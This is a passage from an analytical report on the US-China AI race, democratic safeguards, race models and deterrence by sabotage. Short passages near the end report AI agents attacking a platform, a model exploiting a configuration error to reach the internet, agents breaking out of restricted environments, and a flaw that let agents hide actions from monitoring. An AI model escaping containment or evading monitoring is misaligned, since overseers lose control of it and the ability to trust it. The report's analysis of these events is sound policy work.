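Secrecy would make any abuse harder to correct. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without a full briefing on the atomic bomb, and most members of Congress voted money for it without knowing what it was for. Secrecy also weakens the courts, since people can hardly sue over something they don't know about. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them. Later that year Edward Snowden leaked proof that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme, which had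 been running under secret court orders since 2006, was unlawful. If a lead in AI can become permanent within two or three years, a nine-year delay would be far too long.

### The answers from Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Aschenbrenner relies on the institutions that already control American military power, above all the Constitution, the courts and the chain of command. He reasonably prefers them to a private chief executive, but they have always worked through people. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution, not to the president, and any of them can refuse an unlawful order. If AI systems take over most of their jobs, someone will have to decide in advance which orders the systems refuse, and who may change that decision. Aschenbrenner also compares his Project with a single unchecked chief executive and leaves out the main alternative, which is several companies under strong laws.

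Amodei takes the danger from democratic governments more seriously. In "The Adolescence of Technology", he notes that American law normally keeps the army and the intelligence agencies from turning on citizens, but AI needs so few operators that a government might get around these safeguards, some of which he says are already eroding. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

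Amodei regards domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as completely illegitimate, but existing law may not prevent them. The US government could probably record all public conversations without violating the Constitution. In the past, nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. Amodei would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

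He finds it harder to draw a line for autonomous weapons and for AI that advises on strategy, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. His main fear is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a direct part in oversight. He also wants close scrutiny of AI companies, which might publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware or let one person use huge amounts of compute without accountability.

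These limits are sensible, but the government would have to impose many of them on itself. Amodei complains that American policymakers have rejected most of Anthropic's much milder proposals.

Amodei writes that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects ordinary people to lose this leverage, because states will no longer need them to produce new ideas, run the economy or fight wars. If he is right, a government could respect all of Amodei's red lines and still gradually stop responding to what voters want.

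Citizens may keep political power even if their government no longer needs them as workers or soldiers. Pensioners neither work nor fight, yet they have great influence in rich democracies because they vote. But those democracies still depend on workers and soldiers, and nobody has seen how much power elections give citizens when a government needs neither.

### People without a vote

All these safeguards mainly protect citizens. Mowshowitz also remarks that the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the more extreme possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a de facto world government after a large enough intelligence explosion. If that project were American, about 95 per cent of the people it governed would have no vote in it.

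They would have few legal rights against it either. In 1990 the US Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from American agents. In 2020 it said more generally that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution, though there are exceptions, such as the right of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay to challenge their detention. Congress also lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants.

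Outsiders can sometimes get protection through their own governments. The European Union's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and in 2022 the US government created a way for Europeans to complain about American surveillance. The EU had leverage because American companies wanted the data. Most African governments don't have that kind of leverage, and even Europe might lose it after a decisive American victory in AI.

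This is also a problem for many members of the coalition. A German or Japanese citizen cannot vote for the president at the head of Aschenbrenner's chain of command. Amodei's coalition could do better, provided the other democracies had their own powerful AI instead of just renting it from American companies.

Still, American democracy somewhat protects people who can't vote in it. Journalists expose abuses abroad, and citizens sometimes object to what their government does to foreigners. Opposition at home helped end the American war in Vietnam, though only after more than a million Vietnamese had died. Outsiders therefore have reason to care whether American democracy survives, even if it protects them much less than it protects Americans.

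### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The first serious test of Amodei's limits came within weeks of his essay. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful purpose. ASIS's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that the department's head, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to remove its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

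In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He said that Anthropic's contracts with the department had never included these two uses, and that the department was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He also said the department had threatened both to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. He pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

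The line on surveillance covered only domestic surveillance. Amodei writes that Anthropic supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. He worries, for example, that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a complete picture of anyone's life. He does not say whether foreigners living in the United States would also have been protected, but someone in Lagos clearly would not have been. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* leaves out the word "domestic", which makes the refusal sound broader than it was.

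The line on weapons would probably have done more for people abroad, since American drones are most likely to be used there. But Amodei objected mainly that today's AI is too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, and that proper oversight doesn't exist yet. He thinks fully autonomous weapons may eventually be critical to national defence, and he offered to help the department make them more reliable.

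The Pentagon describes a much wider refusal. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, who told CNBC that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He said a model is a supply chain risk if the department's weapons suppliers can't use it for their work. In court the government gave evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government's evidence is hard to reconcile with Amodei's claim that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

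The Pentagon has a good democratic argument. Voters elected the president and Congress, not Amodei. Giving an AI company a veto over national defence would also concentrate power, and Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon asked for every use that the law allows, and Amodei argues that the law does not yet account for what AI can do. Congress could settle the matter by legislating, which would be better than leaving it to a contract.

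On 3 March Hegseth excluded Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws, and the courts then disagreed about them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on the first, finding "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Lin only stopped it from punishing Anthropic more widely, for example by telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company.

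On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority held that the government did not need to show malicious intent and that, because national security was at stake, it should get the benefit of the doubt where the law was ambiguous. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), notes that the court also excused the lack of a proper hearing because the matter was urgent, as the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. The department has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products. The exclusion still stands, but Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing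 is likely because the same court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

Anthropic could refuse, but it could not stop the government from buying AI elsewhere. Refusing also hurt the company, and other companies will have noticed. The appeals ruling may do more lasting harm. Davidson and colleagues want the army's AI to refuse illegal orders, yet the judges treated a model's refusals as evidence that its maker was a security risk. Refusing to answer a researcher is very different from refusing to join a coup, and the army needs equipment that works. But a supplier that wants to keep its contracts now has less reason to build a model that refuses anything.

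### How strong American checks are now

Two widely used ratings suggest that the United States has weakened as a democracy. In one of them, Nord and colleagues, who work with the Swedish research institute V-Dem, now class the country as an electoral democracy, meaning that it still holds free and fair elections but has weaker limits on its government than a liberal democracy. It had been classed as a liberal democracy for more than fifty years. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24 per cent during 2025, and it dropped from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. The decline was greatest in Congress's ability to restrain the president. The index draws on scholars' ratings, which a statistical model adjusts for differences in strictness.

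Freedom House, an American organisation, is less alarmed and still rates the United States "Free". Its analysts give countries up to four points on each of 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties. *Freedom in the World 2026* gives the United States 81 points out of 100, three fewer than a year earlier. China has scored 9 in recent years.

Both ratings depend on judgement. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found little global decline in more objective measures, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and suggested that experts may have become more pessimistic. That is a reason not to take the 24 per cent too literally. But for AI, V-Dem's finding about Congress is the most worrying, because both Aschenbrenner and Amodei look to other branches of government to oversee the executive.

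The White House accord does little to fill the gap. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. An independent auditor with full access to the models might discover a secret loyalty, which would be valuable. But the reported terms apply to the companies and not to the president, who also chooses the overseer. They would not have stopped the Pentagon from demanding AI without Anthropic's restrictions, and they do nothing for people in other countries.

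### How far this lowers the value of a lead

The invented figures from the comparison of racing with restraint can show how much this matters. Suppose a democratic lead won by racing has a 20 per cent chance of ending in a domestic takeover, a takeover would be as bad for everyone as an authoritarian lead, and restraint carries no such danger. The table shows the risk of catastrophe at which racing stops being better than restraint.

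| Whose welfare counts | No takeover risk | 20% takeover risk from racing |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 37% | 23% |
| Outsiders | 18% | 13% |
| Everyone | 22% | 15% |

Members' limit falls furthest because they have the most freedom to lose. But if a takeover were equally likely under restraint, the limit for everyone would fall only to about 20 per cent. Most of the effect therefore depends on whether racing makes a takeover more likely, through secrecy, emergency powers or a merger of the AI companies. At a one-in-three chance of takeover, racing would lose its whole advantage. In the example, racing gives democracies a 90 per cent chance of leading, but only two-thirds of those leads would stay democratic, so the chance of a lasting democratic lead would be 60 per cent, the same as under restraint.

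Nobody knows the probability that a win would leave power in democratic hands, but it is unlikely to be close to 100 per cent. Someone who wanted to take over the United States would first have to overcome courts, states, elections, rival companies and a free press, while China's leaders already govern without comparable obstacles. Anthropic publicly defied the Pentagon, sued it, won one of two cases and, in November, listed its shares at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A Chinese company probably could not challenge the People's Liberation Army in the same way.

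## Whether a lead over China makes AI development safer

So far, this report has treated racing as more dangerous than restraint. Supporters of both strategies would object that a lead can make AI safer, because it gives the leader time for precautions. If they are right, an American lead could protect people in Kenya or China who never receive any of the promised benefits, because loss of control would endanger them too.

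In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a leader can use part of a healthy lead to get safety right. If the lead is only two months, he expects the United States to rush through the intelligence explosion and build systems vastly smarter than people without being able to pause for key decisions. He also fears that China could steal a copy of an automated AI researcher and then overtake the United States by taking less care. Once superintelligence arrived, it could design new weapons of mass death, such as pathogens that spread silently before they kill. A leader with time to spare could organise a regime to stop those weapons from spreading. Anthropic says that in a close race governments might put off safety laws for fear of falling behind.

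### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this intuition into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0 (a team doesn't mind which team succeeds) to 1 (it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

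Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

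s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing first place, so its safety is

s = min(1, Δ/e)

This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3. The leader would therefore lose the race by being more careful, and the chance of disaster would be no lower. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8.

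Both strategies try to enlarge the lead, but they may also raise enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but only the follower's enmity affects safety in this derivation, and today the follower is China. Export controls, a plan for "robust military superiority" and hopes of an "eternal 1991" give the Communist Party reason to fear an American success. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 while China's enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, safety stays at 0.4. If the lead grows only to 0.3 and enmity rises to 0.9, safety falls to 0.33. Aschenbrenner's promise not to interfere in China's affairs should lower enmity, but he would make it only once the United States was clearly going to win, when the most dangerous part of the race might be over. An earlier promise would improve safety more, if Chinese leaders could believe it.

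Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the overall chance of disaster when the teams' capabilities are random, depending on how much the teams know about them. The table applies their formulas to a case where every team's capability is between 0 and 1, so that capability and precautions matter about equally.

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
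|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that knows its rival is close behind cuts its precautions sharply, whereas a team that knows nothing has to choose one level of precaution for every possibility. The United States and China are closer to the bottom row, where teams know everyone's capability, because public tests show both of them roughly where they stand. But hiding the results might not help. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and lower enmity reduces the danger in every row. When enmity is fairly low, teams are also safer if they know everyone's capability than if each knows only its own.

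In every case in the table, extra teams make the race more dangerous. The paper's exception is a race in which teams know only their own capability, and capability matters much more than precautions. Only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Merging the American companies would reduce the number of teams, but it would carry the risk to democracy already described.

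These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, such as certain knowledge of capabilities and a race that settles immediately into its final state. Other simplifications seem more serious for the United States and China. The model measures a lead in the same units as safety, and nobody knows how to convert a month of progress into those units. It assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it is creating, but a real laboratory could underestimate the danger and take more risk than the formula implies. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that the follower's capability doesn't depend on the leader's, although Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. Finally, it assumes that any team can make its AI perfectly safe if it is willing to go slowly enough, which Tegmark doubts.

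### How far ahead the United States is

Aschenbrenner's example of a healthy lead is two years, and Anthropic wants 12 to 24 months. Most recent estimates put the actual lead at about half Anthropic's minimum. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the gap at six to seven months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November 2026, cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by the same amount. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that models with published weights, which include most of the leading Chinese ones,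 were three to six months behind.

Some headlines make the race look much closer. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent in October. These are differences in test scores, which can shrink simply because a test has become too easy to tell good models apart. Harder tests show a wider gap. Tom's Hardware cites an index, whose methods had recently changed, on which the best American model scored 65 in November and the best Chinese one 47. The healthy-lead argument is about time, so the estimates in months are more useful.

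The gap may be growing, and Tom's Hardware suggests that it could reach nine months. Tom's Hardware reports that Washington has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in Asian data centres, one of the loopholes Anthropic wanted to close, and that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases as a result. American companies have also made distillation harder.

ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its laboratories could not follow the American companies so closely. They save effort by learning from American models through distillation, and from published research, leaked secrets, and conversations at San Francisco house parties. Anthropic's minimum lead of 12 months therefore looks achievable only if the United States cuts off most of these channels, and no democracy is likely to stop researchers from talking at parties. Cutting off these channels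 does not look like enough on its own to produce a two-year lead.

But the comparison with cycling also suggests that the United States may need a smaller lead than Aschenbrenner thought. He assumes that a leader who pauses for six months loses about six months of its lead. ChinaTalk argues that if American laboratories held back their new models for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have roughly six months' worth fewer models to learn from, so the balance might not change much. Restricting American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, since each further step in capability takes several times more compute and China has few chips. Both conclusions, to which ChinaTalk attaches caveats, count against the common assumption that China would progress at the same speed whatever the Americans did.

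If the United States stops China from learning from American models, the American lead grows, but Chinese progress then depends less on American progress. A later American pause would shrink the lead more, because China would no longer slow down when the United States did.

### Whether anyone would spend the lead

A country's lead doesn't automatically give its companies time to be careful. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google as well as DeepSeek. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, nearly all the leading Western laboratories have models that rank between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The United States could be seven months ahead of China while its leading company was barely ahead of its closest competitor.

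Anthropic's safety policy shows how competition can weaken safety commitments. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models past certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

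Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation when it announced the change. It often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this did not prove that they could help someone build a weapon. Governments had done less than it had hoped. And one company alone might be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights against the most capable intelligence services. Anthropic says it could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards weakly enough to meet easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

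The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still contains a conditional promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own do not yet match them.

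This applies the healthy-lead argument to one company, and the lead must be over every competitor. A two-year American lead over China would not trigger the promise if OpenAI were a month behind Anthropic. Aschenbrenner could reply that this is why he wants a single project. But Amodei's coalition leaves the companies separate, so a lead over China would make AI development safer only if laws or an agreement also restrained American companies.

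Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if careful companies stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards, although GovAI's first reaction to the change was rather negative. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Since April the policy has said that Anthropic may also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic now says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement when competition is fiercest.

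However, companies did slow down in 2026 even though their rivals were close. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in "Path to Astra". At the end of August, Anthropic announced in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

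In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with tighter security and no internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident, so OpenAI was willing to stop while its main rival moved ahead.

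These pauses are good evidence that a company can take useful precautions without a lead of 12 months, let alone 24. But each lasted only weeks, and most followed a failure that outsiders would have noticed or eventually heard about. Aschenbrenner has in mind a pause of perhaps six months, at a time when AI is improving very quickly and the danger may still be theoretical. It is unclear whether a company would pause that long with a competitor a few weeks behind. A government could order all its companies to wait, so that none would lose ground to another, but it would then have to decide that its lead over China was large enough.

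The US might never feel far enough ahead to slow down. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and that they should keep this lead "as large as possible". Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them seemed to have a clear answer. In "Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing", she argues that the implicit answer is always "the larger, the better". Tests throughout the past year have shown that Chinese models are behind, yet people keep saying that China is catching up, often because they confuse its ambitions with its achievements. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

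She could be right about the politics even if spending a lead would make everyone safer.

How a country widens its lead also matters. Export controls slow the follower down, but in his 2024 plan, Amodei also calls for scaling up quickly, and Qian lists letting AI improve itself among the ways to pull ahead. If the United States gains a year by going faster and then spends that year on safety, it reaches superintelligence no later than it would have at its original pace. If it doesn't use the year for safety, it gets there with less preparation.

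### Tegmark's suicide race

Everything so far assumes that a careful developer could control superintelligence if it had enough time. Tegmark, in *The Hopium Wars: the AGI Entente Delusion*, thinks that nobody will learn to do so before AGI arrives. He presents his case as an argument from US national security, but he also says that his alternative would be better for humanity as a whole. Its main steps are:

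1. If the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety.
2. Companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
3. The winner would therefore lose control of its own system, and everyone would suffer, including the winner's citizens.

Tegmark calls the race for advanced AI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either reaches the finish line, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. In the model, this would mean that no team could raise its safety much above zero, however large its lead.

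He supports the second step by arguing that forecasts of AGI have moved from decades away to a few years, while research on control has turned out harder than many people expected. Most of that research is on training models not to say harmful things, which doesn't prevent them from having harmful goals. He compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He thinks the first AGI will probably combine a language model with memory, software tools and other systems, and that research on controlling such combinations has barely begun. He notes that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that AI could take over, and that they differ from him mainly in expecting humans to stay in control.

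Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan. He says any company that claims to have a secret plan is lying, because a company with a real one would share it in case a rival won the race and could not control its AI. But a company might keep a real plan secret because it expected to win, or because the plan would reveal how to build the system. His forecast about control also rests largely on his own judgement of the field, although his research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017.

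The incidents of 2026 give his view some support. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. People regained control each time, and companies can learn from such failures, but a company that struggles to contain today's agents has not shown that it could contain a superintelligence.

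If Tegmark is right about control, a superintelligence would obey neither a dictator nor the democracies trying to stop him, so the fear of dictatorship gives nobody a reason to race. A reader commenting under the essay instead thinks the main question is whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule.

The value of a lead therefore depends on how long it would take to learn to control advanced AI. If that took three more months, the United States could probably do the work within its present lead. If it took 18 months, the kind of lead Anthropic wants could prevent a catastrophe. Tegmark is prepared to wait "another couple of decades", and a lead over China could not last that long while both sides kept competing. Nobody knows how long the work would take, but the healthy-lead argument holds only if it would take longer than the present lead allows and less time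 than a larger lead could last.

### Would a less careful developer get there first?

Supporters of the race have a strong reply. Even if American companies are not careful enough, their stopping might only mean that a less careful developer built the same system. Anthropic offers evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful:

- In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks.
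- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) on DeepSeek's R1-0528. The model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the test.
- An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about such weapons far more often than leading American models did.

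Chinese companies also often publish the weights of capable models, which carries the dangers already mentioned. Although Anthropic competes with these companies and the 94 per cent figure comes from an agency of the rival government, the difference is too large to dismiss.

This evidence is mainly about misuse, though. A model that helps a criminal is still under a person's control. A laboratory could be bad at blocking malicious requests and good at containing its agents, or the reverse. It may also run more evaluations than it publishes, although outsiders have no reason to trust tests they can't see. Anthropic says a growing number of researchers in China's laboratories and policy community are worried about safety, but that the laboratories' practices still fall short of American ones.

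A company's nationality is an imperfect guide to how careful it is about safety. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, grades AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C or C+, while the American companies xAI and Meta received no better than a D, similar to the grades of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. A lead for the United States therefore does not guarantee that the leading company will be as cautious as Anthropic.

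The reply also depends on China reaching superintelligence soon after an American pause, which is less likely if Chinese laboratories rely on American models and chips. 80,000 Hours puts American computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A pause of a few months would probably not let China take the lead, but a pause of several years might, because China would have time to build its own chips and do its own research. Aschenbrenner himself says the Communist Party might see AI as a threat to its rule and restrict it heavily, though he wouldn't count on it.

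The argument about a less careful developer is therefore a good reason not to stop alone for years, but a much weaker reason not to slow down now.

### A risk that outsiders did not choose

At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" with AI at 25 per cent. In a 2023 interview on *The Logan Bartlett Show*, he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. He said this included misuse by people or nations and conflict between them, as well as failures of the AI itself.

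Amodei's figure of 25 per cent can't be put straight into the comparison of racing with restraint, because it may include outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship, which the formula counts separately. With the invented figures used earlier, a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe is below the limit for members (37 per cent) but above those for outsiders (18) and for everyone (22), so members should race and an impartial judge should object. If the separately counted outcomes made up half of Amodei's figure, the risk of catastrophe would be 12.5 per cent, and racing would be better for all three. His figure is also for AI as a whole, and he has not said how much of the danger comes from racing or how much a lead would remove.

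Even so, Amodei's estimate is far higher than the risks governments accept from other technologies. Tegmark notes that American regulators require the risk of a reactor meltdown to be below 0.0001 per cent a year. Amodei's figure is 250,000 times higher. AI could do far more good than a reactor, and his estimate covers a single transition rather than a year, but few people would let a neighbour take such a chance with their lives for any benefit.

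Most of the people at risk have no say in the decision. Americans can vote for a government that regulates AI, and citizens of other coalition countries might influence the US government through their own, but a farmer in Bangladesh can do neither. Supporters of the race can answer that she hasn't agreed to a Chinese superintelligence either, or to the diseases that AI might cure, and that every policy exposes somebody to a danger they did not choose. This is a fair answer if the coalition's lead reduces the total risk she faces. But if American companies are creating a danger years before China could, they are adding to her risk, and she has much the same complaint as Goodin's Canadians would have about an American reactor.

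Her interests also affect how much of its lead the coalition should give up by slowing down. Members would accept more risk than outsiders to avoid an authoritarian victory, so a coalition that consulted only its own members would speed up again too soon. The race model gives a similar result. In the invented figures, an authoritarian lead is worth 10 to members and a democratic lead is worth 100, so their enmity is 0.9. If the coalition counted everyone equally, its enmity would be about 0.4, and it would take fewer risks to avoid finishing second. Independent evaluators from countries such as India and Brazil could at least check whether the coalition was using its lead for safety, but their access would not mean that the people of those countries had consented.

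## The risk of war and who would bear it

Racing could also lead to war. If Chinese leaders shared Aschenbrenner's belief that a short lead in superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, and saw the United States pulling ahead, they would expect to be defenceless soon. That would give them a reason to attack early, because any attack they could make would work better now than later.

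### The incentive to strike first

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner admits that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He explains in a footnote that everyone else will have only a limited time before the leader is permanently out of reach, so they will have a strong incentive to disable its data centres before it can use superintelligence to build missile defences or swarms of drones.

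How strong the incentive is depends on what the rival expects. Suppose the present situation is worth 100 to China's leaders, a decisive American advantage would be worth d to them, and an attack would be worth w, after allowing for retaliation. Let p be the chance, in their view, that the American lead will become decisive. They do better by attacking than by waiting if

p > (100 − w) / (100 − d)

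If d is 0 and an open attack on American data centres is worth 40 to them (both values are invented), they would attack once they thought a decisive American lead was more than 60 per cent likely. Covert sabotage carries less danger of retaliation, so it could be worth more to them. If it were worth 80, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent.

Aschenbrenner's remedy is to offer Beijing a deal once an American victory is clear. But by then China would be almost sure to lose and would have its last chance to act. Suppose the deal would be worth 70 to China's leaders if the United States kept it. If they were sure of losing, they would prefer the deal to an open attack only if they thought the United States at least 57 per cent likely to keep its word. They would prefer covert sabotage even to a deal they fully trusted. Other figures would change these results, but the commitment problem would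 remain. An earlier offer would be easier to believe, because China could still go back to racing if the United States broke the deal.

Taiwan's AI chip factories make the danger worse. Aschenbrenner points out that 2027, his rough date for AGI, is also the year by which many analysts expected China to be ready to invade the island. He compares the situation to one in which most of the world's uranium was in Berlin in 1960. China might be ready to invade and still decide not to, but if it could not buy the chips, it would lose less than the United States from a war that destroyed the factories. Aschenbrenner sees "a real chance" that the last stage of the race will take place during a world war.

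### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also expects rivals to attack, but argues that this expectation could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a state tries to get superintelligence for itself, its rivals will sabotage the project, so a sensible state will not try. They argue on national security grounds and want the West to stay at the forefront of AI. But the idea also has some appeal from an impartial view, since a stalemate could spare outsiders both an unchecked winner and a reckless race.

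The attacks would become more serious in stages:

1. Spies read an AI company's internal messages and learn what it is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power plants that supply it.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centre or its power supply.
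5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or the conflict spreads in other ways.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the fourth stage will probably be unnecessary, because AI projects are easy to sabotage by other means. Building a large data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

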